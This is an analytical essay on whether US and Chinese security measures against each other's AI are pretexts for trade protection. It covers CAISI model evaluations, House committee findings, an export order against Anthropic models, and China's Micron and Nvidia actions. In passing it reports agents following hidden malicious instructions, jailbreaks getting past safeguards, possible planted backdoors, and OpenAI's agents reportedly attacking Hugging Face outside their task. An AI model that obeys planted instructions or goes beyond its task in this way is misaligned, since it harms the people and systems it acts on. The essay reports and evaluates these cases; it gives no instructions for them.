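The United States and China have both cited security to discourage their companies from using the other's AI technology. American officials publish tests of Chinese models and have discussed ways to keep those models out of the US market. Chinese officials have told operators of important networks to stop buying one American firm's memory chips, and have questioned another firm about alleged backdoors in its AI chips. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two American models. Few of these measures are likely to reach a WTO panel, but outsiders can still check each for the signs of a pretext.

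### CAISI's mandate

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the government's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published its evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI.

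President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. It also asks CAISI to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether "adversary" systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence. CAISI therefore does both technical testing and industrial policy work.

CAISI treats American developers largely as partners. Its role under the Action Plan includes collaborating with them, and it helps test their new models before release. The assessments of particular models that NIST has listed since the 2025 reorganisation all concern Chinese developers, with American models used for comparison. A serious flaw in a Chinese model is therefore more likely to make headlines than one in an American model, though this does not make the measurements wrong.

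Three senior CAISI officials will also move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed this to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may well improve coordination, but it will also make foreign governments less inclined to treat CAISI's findings as purely technical.

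### What CAISI measured

CAISI's first large evaluation appeared in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

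The security results were worse for DeepSeek. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can encounter malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow them. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

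Lutnick said these results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only three models from one Chinese company, so they could not show that Chinese AI in general was dangerous, let alone AI from France or South Korea.

CAISI has since evaluated models from two more Chinese companies, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which makes GLM and calls itself Z.ai abroad.

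| Chinese model | Published | American open-weight model named | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | gpt-oss | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | gpt-oss | Ahead of gpt-oss on 7 of 8 benchmarks, behind GPT-5 on 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | About 8 months behind the best American models |
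| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None | Better at cyberattack tasks than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

To express a gap between models in months, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

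By its own figures, DeepSeek is only about two months behind. The difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results, which guards against picking tests that would embarrass DeepSeek. It also used some tests that it keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, but this means DeepSeek cannot repeat those tests. Private tests do not account for the whole gap, because on CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking challenges, CAISI scored DeepSeek's model at 32% and GPT-5.5 at 71%.

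CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, which it would have had little reason to do if it were inventing hazards. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, after reaching the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek in 2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model, and that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak.

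The same assessment also had worrying results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in developing exploits, it scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

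One of CAISI's measures, which has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense, counts how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English. This matters to someone who gets news through the model, but hardly at all to a company using it to write code. The test also covers only one government's talking points, so it cannot show whether American models lean towards Washington's.

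### Comparing downloaded models with online services

CAISI included American open-weight models in its comparisons in 2025, but it named none in its main comparisons in 2026. The earlier comparisons showed that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 but beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on everything except one set of hacking challenges. However, NIST's summary of the DeepSeek security results averages the American models together, which hides any difference between gpt-oss and the closed models.

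The right comparison depends on the question. To measure how much a new model adds to criminals' abilities, evaluators should compare it with the best models of any kind. But a test of whether Chinese developers are careless about safety should compare their open-weight models with American open-weight models, because releasing the weights weakens safeguards no matter who releases them.

The set-up of the GLM-5.2 tests shows the difficulty. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. In the safety tests, it used the American models as the public receives them, including any filters their developers run to block dangerous requests. A downloaded model has no such filters unless the user adds them. CAISI acknowledged that testing GLM-5.2 through Zhipu's online service might have given different results, especially on safety. Its results are a fair guide for a company that plans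 to download the model, but a weaker guide to whether Zhipu is less careful than OpenAI, which also publishes an open-weight model that users can run without filters.

CAISI may have had no close American match for the newest Chinese models. But gpt-oss would still have been useful in the safety tests, since a weaker model can have stronger safeguards.

Other testers have confirmed the main findings about capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In a separate analysis, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the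 best closed models on cyber tasks.

The tests therefore pass the first check for a pretext, because they measure a real hazard and other laboratories get similar results. The choice of which models to criticise publicly is less even-handed. CAISI's evaluations are good evidence about the models it has tested, but Lutnick used the first one to promote American products.

### The options discussed in July 2026

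An evaluation does not stop anyone from using a model. In July 2026, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to go further. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Axios report, describes four ideas that officials had already considered:

- The Commerce Department could put several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List.
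- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office could issue warnings about the laboratories.
- The president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' safety and accept liability for incidents.
- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers to protect supply chains. It had circulated a draft rule in the summer of 2025.

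None of these ideas had gone through, because other officials feared that heavy regulation would stifle innovation, but some of those opponents had since left the government. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, one source told Axios that what was really happening was "slower and more durable", and mentioned procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on companies.

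The Entity List mainly controls what Americans may supply to a listed company, and does not by itself stop them from downloading a model that the company has published, although 凤凰网科技 describes a listing as making American companies seek permission to use a laboratory's technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face nonetheless used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. A listing may still discourage customers who want to avoid legal questions about using a listed company's product.

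Host liability would have a much stronger effect. Nobody can guarantee that a large AI model will never cause an incident, so a cautious cloud company would probably refuse to host Chinese models. Liability for hosting any open-weight model would be a harsh safety rule. If the government imposed it only for Chinese models, the rule would be based on origin, and the government would have to explain why an American model with equally weak safeguards deserved an exemption.

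Official warnings can also deter buyers without banning anything. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted that warnings would have this effect on American companies. This is plausible, because a bank's security chief who ignores an NSA warning may lose her job if something goes wrong, whereas nobody will blame her for choosing a more expensive American model. The government would not have to prove its case in court, because there would be no ban for a company to challenge.

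David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, objected that the restrictions would help the leading closed American laboratories. He called them a duopoly in model revenue and accused them of trying to use the government to eliminate open-source competitors. A person close to the administration told Axios that some of these laboratories or their supporters proposed new limits on open models every three to five months. The Chinese analysts Zhang interviewed for the state-run *Global Times* made a similar complaint about the United States as a whole, saying it was anxious about losing its monopoly.

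OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly gain if their cheapest competitors disappeared, but as with the timber companies that profited from protecting the spotted owl, this does not settle whether the danger is real. The timing is more suggestive, because the pressure revived just after Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a public ranking for web programming, and three days before UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3's cyber skills. Officials may have seen early results, and GLM-5.2 had already given them reason to worry. But a ban on all Chinese models then would have been hard to explain by safety alone, because some of those models were far less dangerous than others and officials had not said what a Chinese developer could do to pass.

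### GLM-5.3 and the government advisory

The evidence of danger became stronger after Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic then published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete exploits without human help and that simple techniques got round its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

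Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its comparison deserves some caution. But organisations without a competing model also found that GLM-5.3 has strong cyber skills. The security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

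Zhipu presented the model as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source software for flaws. The claim has some support. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help with its investigation. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can use GLM-5.3. But Zhipu acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modify and use the model once the weights were public.

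In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, issued a joint advisory, which two House committees later used in an investigation of Chinese models. The government had set aside the option of official warnings in 2025, but was now using it. An advisory is a mild measure that leaves the decision to the buyer, and by September there was public evidence to justify one. Whether it becomes an unofficial ban depends on how federal agencies treat companies that keep using Chinese models.

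### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both Republicans, released a report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. The committees had begun by sending letters to companies in April, and they questioned Airbnb, the food delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these firms used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

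The report mixes safety with commerce. Only one of its five main findings is mainly about security. The others cover how widely Americans use Chinese models, why those models are cheap and popular, distillation, and China's strategy for making other countries dependent.

The security evidence is substantial. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the NIST assessment of GLM-5.3 and an American developer's finding that the model matched Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say that anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

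The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Other measurements suggest a slightly longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The difference matters little for policy, because a hospital that needs a year to update its software is exposed either way.

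This evidence supports better defences more than limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. If the United States banned business use, criminals could still download GLM-5.3 because its weights would remain on the internet. The ban might also take a useful tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

A different hazard could justify limits on business use. A Chinese model might contain hidden behaviour planted by its developer, or be easy for outsiders to hijack. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such problems, and no laboratory can prove that a model has no backdoor. For some uses, such as controlling a power grid, this uncertainty may be reason enough to exclude a supplier that answers to a rival government. It is a much weaker reason to stop a company from using a model to count stock. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers can also keep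 using the model if the developer cuts off relations, whereas the home battery depends on its maker's servers.

Vulnerability to hijacking is easier to test, and the results vary by model. DeepSeek's 2025 models did badly and GLM-5.2 did fairly well. A performance standard, such as a maximum success rate for hijacking attacks, would address this risk better than a rule based on the developer's nationality, and would also identify an American model that is easy to hijack.

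The committees also raise concerns about market share. They describe Chinese developers selling at a loss with support from state investors, gaining customers, and then tightening their licence terms. If this is true, it could be a good reason for trade remedies or for subsidising American models, but it does not show that the Chinese models are unsafe. The chairmen's comparison with Huawei and the Chinese drone maker DJI combines the concerns about market share and safety, since the United States spent billions of dollars removing equipment that had been cheap to buy. In another appeal about Chinese competition, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models and gave economic security as the reason, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

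The argument against distillation is also mostly commercial. The committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models. That would harm the American developers and break their terms of use. But a model that can attack a bank is just as dangerous if it was trained without distillation. Preventing distillation could improve safety by delaying the next powerful open-weight release, though the committees emphasize the loss of American companies' lead more.

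The 12 recommendations follow both lines of argument. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluating Chinese models systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. The committees also want an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. A list that covered models from every country would be a mild, even-handed measure and would help companies find a faulty model quickly.

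The proposal for an American open-weight programme weakens the charge that the report simply protects closed laboratories, since it would give them a new domestic competitor. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, says the committees also examined whether American firms had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. The narrow bar covering sensitive infrastructure has a plausible security purpose. The bar covering all federal contract work is harder to judge. It makes sense for a contractor that handles military data, but much less sense for one that uses a Chinese model to translate a public brochure.

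### What is in force in the United States

In late November 2026, the committees were still recommending restrictions and said that American businesses widely used Chinese models. The United States therefore had no general ban on private companies using Chinese open-weight models.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI evaluations | Published, without legal force |
| Entity List | Covers Zhipu |
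| Official warning | Joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory since September 2026 |
| Federal procurement | CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation at the buying stage; House committees recommend a bar in contract work |
| Liability for hosts | Considered by the White House; not adopted by July 2026 |
| Supply-chain rule | Drafted in 2025, then blocked by other officials |
| AI bill of materials | Recommended by the House committees |

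The procurement agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, gives CAISI's measurements more practical weight. It covers a government AI platform called USAi. An agency can easily defend rejecting a model that failed a published test American models must also pass. If it rejected a model only because of the developer's nationality, it would have to rely on the argument about hidden behaviour or the power of the Chinese government.

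### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most drastic American action of 2026 was against an American company. On 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

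Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day. The government did not publish the evidence, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding, or whether Anthropic had a proper chance to respond.

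The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But someone who sends a question to a model on an American server receives only an answer, and the software stays there. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that raises this objection. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

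The order was also a poor fit for the reported hazard. If the safeguards had a weakness, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign criminal could. Meanwhile, a hospital in Canada lost access despite posing no threat. Temporarily suspending the risky functions for all users, with a date for review, would have matched the problem better. The order reduced the risk from Americans only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest.

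Some of the background suggests a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the armed forces could use its models. A senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei a liar. Rasser accepts that some people would see the order as retaliation, but his criticism does not depend on that motive. He argues that even a sound security finding needed an established process, with an independent check and a proportionate remedy.

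The order's speed and short duration are consistent with a real emergency. It cut off allies and rivals alike, so no foreign competitor was the obvious target. The public evidence is too thin to call the security justification a pretext. But the order shows that a government can shut down a leading AI model on security grounds without telling the public why. Foreign companies that build on American models now have reason to worry about their supplier, much as the House committees gave American companies reason to worry about China.

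### China's decision on Micron

Three years earlier, China had used an unpublished security finding against an American company. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began reviewing products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. On 21 May it said the products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecoms and transport networks, to stop buying them.

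The CAC did not say what the problems were. Micron's storage drives run their own internal software, which could in principle hide malicious code, so the claim was not absurd. But nobody outside the review could test it, and Micron had no published list of defects to repair.

The regulator also cited supply-chain risks, and here China had a stronger argument. In October 2022 the United States had sharply restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In December it put YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, on the Entity List. A Chinese telecoms operator could reasonably worry about losing access to American parts. But that worry applied to every American chip supplier, and the CAC singled out one whose products China could replace fairly easily. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea made similar chips, and Chinese producers wanted a larger share of the market.

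Micron estimated in June 2023 that the decision put at risk about half of its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. The CAC had limited the decision to critical infrastructure, which makes it easier to defend, but the warning could also make other customers cautious.

Retaliation explains China's choice of Micron much better than a defect does, although China could have found a genuine defect and kept it secret. It published no evidence, announced no comparable review of domestic memory makers, and gave Micron no conditions for returning to the market. The decision came during a dispute over American chip controls, on the last day of a G7 summit that had discussed China's economic pressure on other countries.

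### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, and asked it to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had blocked its sale in April, then agreed in July to let sales resume.

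China had a better reason for concern than in the Micron case. Members of the US Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to report their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and claimed that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips as mature. Because American politicians were openly discussing such features, China had good reason to ask whether they already existed.

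Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches", and argued that building them in would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The CAC published no test result that contradicted the denial. A proposed law is evidence that a future chip might be able to report its location, but not that the H20 already could.

When China summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in the H20 chip, its request for documents was a proportionate first step. Its later actions looked more like industrial policy. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers stood to gain. China's wish to avoid depending on American chips is a real security interest, as MacCarthy's account of Chinese thinking suggests,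 and it would remain even if Nvidia could prove that the H20 had no backdoor. The alleged backdoor therefore explains the summons reasonably well, but not much of the later pressure on buyers.

### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. It also notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, though these terms are set by companies, not the government.

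A limit on releasing the most capable models could be a genuine safety measure, since nobody can recall a model like GLM-5.3 after publication. The rule's scope would help show whether safety was its purpose. If China barred developers from publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of cyber skill, at home or abroad, the rule would fit the danger. If Chinese companies could still download the model freely, the rule would do little to keep it from criminals, because copies would soon leak across the border. It would mainly give Beijing something to withhold from foreign customers.

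Such a limit would also contradict China's public position. In March 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China encouraged open source to make AI more accessible, according to Zhang. Until Beijing adopts a rule and explains it, there is no policy to judge. The committees treat the reported plan as a sign that cheap Chinese models could become a trap. But if China withheld its most dangerous models, it would also be doing part of what American security officials want.

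## Why do governments distrust each other's proposals for AI rules?

If other countries copy a government's AI rules, that government's companies gain even when the rules are sensible, because they already comply while foreign competitors have to pay for changes. They also know the tests. If a third country adopts a Chinese set of test questions, Chinese developers will have practised on it for years, and Chinese laboratories will be the obvious ones to mark the answers. The rules also reflect values, because somebody has to decide which chatbot answers count as harmful, including answers about politics.

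A government can gain in these ways without planning to. Aaronson (2025) observes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that some countries' AI policies discriminate among foreign firms "with or without direct intent". She adds that most countries have not adopted such policies, and that the ones that did tend to be rich and already strong in AI, such as the United States, China and European Union members.

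Some people openly discuss the advantage of setting the rules for AI. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, argued that democracies must lead in AI and "can shape the rules and norms" that govern it. A Chinese official who reads this has reason to look for a hidden advantage in any American proposal, and American officials read Chinese plans with the same suspicion.

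### China's proposals

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and for governments to test AI systems according to their risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a fairly clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 China followed with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

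China has a reasonable case. Most countries have no leading AI developer and little influence over those that do. Washington has preferred to work with allies, while a body open to everyone would at least give Indonesia or Kenya a vote. China also offers poorer countries training, laboratories and data centres. In July 2026, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, told a UN meeting that China was helping countries to share the benefits of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. That is a modest request from a country with the world's second most advanced AI industry.

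Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the American case for suspicion in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, arguing that Chinese officials have so far treated the safety of AI models mainly as a way to protect the regime. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists threats to "ideological safety" among the risks of AI. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for sensitive politics, which covers territorial claims, history and major national policies. A country that used these documents to define safe AI would also adopt some of the Communist Party's censorship.

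### The standard for training data

Chinese rules from 2023 require any generative AI model offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values". The standard TC260-003 describes how developers can check that their models comply. Its list of 31 risks includes inciting people to subvert the state, but also ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets.

Wong and Fedasiuk explain that the standard requires a developer to sample 4,000 items from a collection of training data and blacklist the collection as a source if more than 200 of them (5%) contain "illegal and negative" information. The standard also tells developers to suspend users who keep trying to make a model produce forbidden content.

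The sampling method is sound. If the developer picks the 4,000 items at random, the result will usually be within 0.7 percentage points of the true share. A collection in which 4% of the items are forbidden would fail less than once in a thousand times, and one with 6% would pass less than once in two hundred. The procedure is also cheap, because a few people can read 4,000 items in days.

The problem is which content the audit counts as forbidden. A newspaper archive would fail if 6% of its articles discussed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the developer could not use the other 94% either. A regulator elsewhere could use the same procedure with a different list to keep out bomb-making instructions. An American objection to the list is therefore much stronger than an objection to the audit.

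Filtering training data also has effects outside China. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat the Chinese government's official wording on Taiwan. Even when researchers download a copy and remove its basic filters, the model still reflects the political slant of its training data.

### How American firms could lose

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if more countries adopt training-data audits, registers of approved algorithms and labelling rules modelled on China's, an American developer will have three bad options in each country: build a separate version of its model, leave the market to Chinese competitors, or comply and be blamed for censorship. Google faced a similar choice with its search engine in China. It entered in 2006, censoring its own results, and withdrew in 2010. Employee protests ended an attempt to return in 2018.

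The cost of maintaining a separate version of a model is a greater obstacle when a few small countries each write their own rules, and a smaller one as more countries adopt the same standard. Suppose a version costs $10 million a year to maintain and would bring in $4 million from one small country, so the developer stays out. If ten such countries adopted identical rules, one version could serve them all and bring in $40 million. The political objection would remain, since the American company would be censoring its model in ten countries instead of one.

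Chinese firms may not comply as automatically as Wong and Fedasiuk expect, either. A government that copies the Chinese audit will probably write its own list of forbidden content. Vietnam, for example, disputes Beijing's claims in the South China Sea, and a Chinese model that repeats those claims could break a Vietnamese rule on territorial sovereignty. In its own initiative, China tells AI suppliers to respect the laws and sovereignty of the countries they sell to, so Beijing would find it awkward to complain.

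### How far Chinese rules have spread

China is trying to write more standards. According to official Chinese figures cited by Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals in 2025 with ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Many concerned AI and the internet. Chinese organisations also tried to lead work on 285 international standards that year, many more than in 2024.

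A proposal still needs other members' approval, and in 2006 ISO voted down China's wireless security scheme, WAPI. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge debate over whether China's filings reflect skill or just an effort to maximise volume. But a successful proposal can matter a good deal, because the WTO's preference for international standards can turn a voluntary ISO document into law in many countries.

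China has had more success with its neighbours. It has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts are under way to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In September 2025, China and ASEAN agreed to launch an AI safety network in 2026. Wong and Fedasiuk expect China to gain the most influence through infrastructure, because a ministry that buys Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules. They report that Chinese firms have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. That averages only about $23 million per country per year, though the money may be concentrated in a few countries.

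Yet Wong and Fedasiuk name no country that has adopted a training-data audit like the one in TC260-003, or any American company that has lost a foreign market because of one. Their argument is a forecast, and it may prove right, since standards take years to spread and are hard to replace once regulators and engineers have learned them. For now, the evidence that China wants this influence is stronger than the evidence that it has used it to exclude anyone. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that Chinese engagement may have been mostly for show, and their main advice to Washington is to join the international talks it has been avoiding.

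### Amodei's plan to slow AI

In September 2026 a proposal from an American company provoked an equally suspicious reaction in Beijing, although the US government did not adopt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, although it had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

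His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could find ways to verify it.

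Amodei also wanted the United States to slow China down, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

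Two days after the essay came out, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

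Other Chinese critics saw a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. In June, after Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

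Some Americans had the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay made a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The heads of two competitors, OpenAI and SpaceX, nonetheless endorsed the essay. They would have been unlikely to do so if they thought only Anthropic stood to gain.

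Distrust of Anthropic in China extends beyond officials and state newspapers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. He also admitted that he kept working partly because other companies would carry on if he stopped.

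### Can one proposal serve both safety and containment?

Amodei's two aims fit together better than Xiang suggests. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei said his plan would let democracies slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. CAISI put that lead at about eight months in May 2026, which is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped to gain for safety research. Unless China slows down too, the United States can get the additional time only by lengthening its lead. If chip controls delayed China by ten more months, for example, American developers could spend up to 18 months on safety before Chinese ones caught up.

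As with Hansen's proposal on distillation, this helps safety only if American companies spend the extra months on it. Amodei's prediction of a significantly wider lead suggests that he would keep some of those months as a lead. He also has a separate reason to want one. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks (the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend) that American companies are preventing. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he writes, they could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

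The military argument is about who controls AI, so neither safer Chinese models nor a Chinese promise to slow down would answer it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei summarised his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would therefore be asked to limit its AI with no prospect of better chips in return. It would still benefit if American models became safer, because an attack on the whole internet would hit China too. But an agreement that slowed both countries equally would leave China behind for as long as it lasted. Xin Qiang of Fudan University made this objection more generally, saying that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages.

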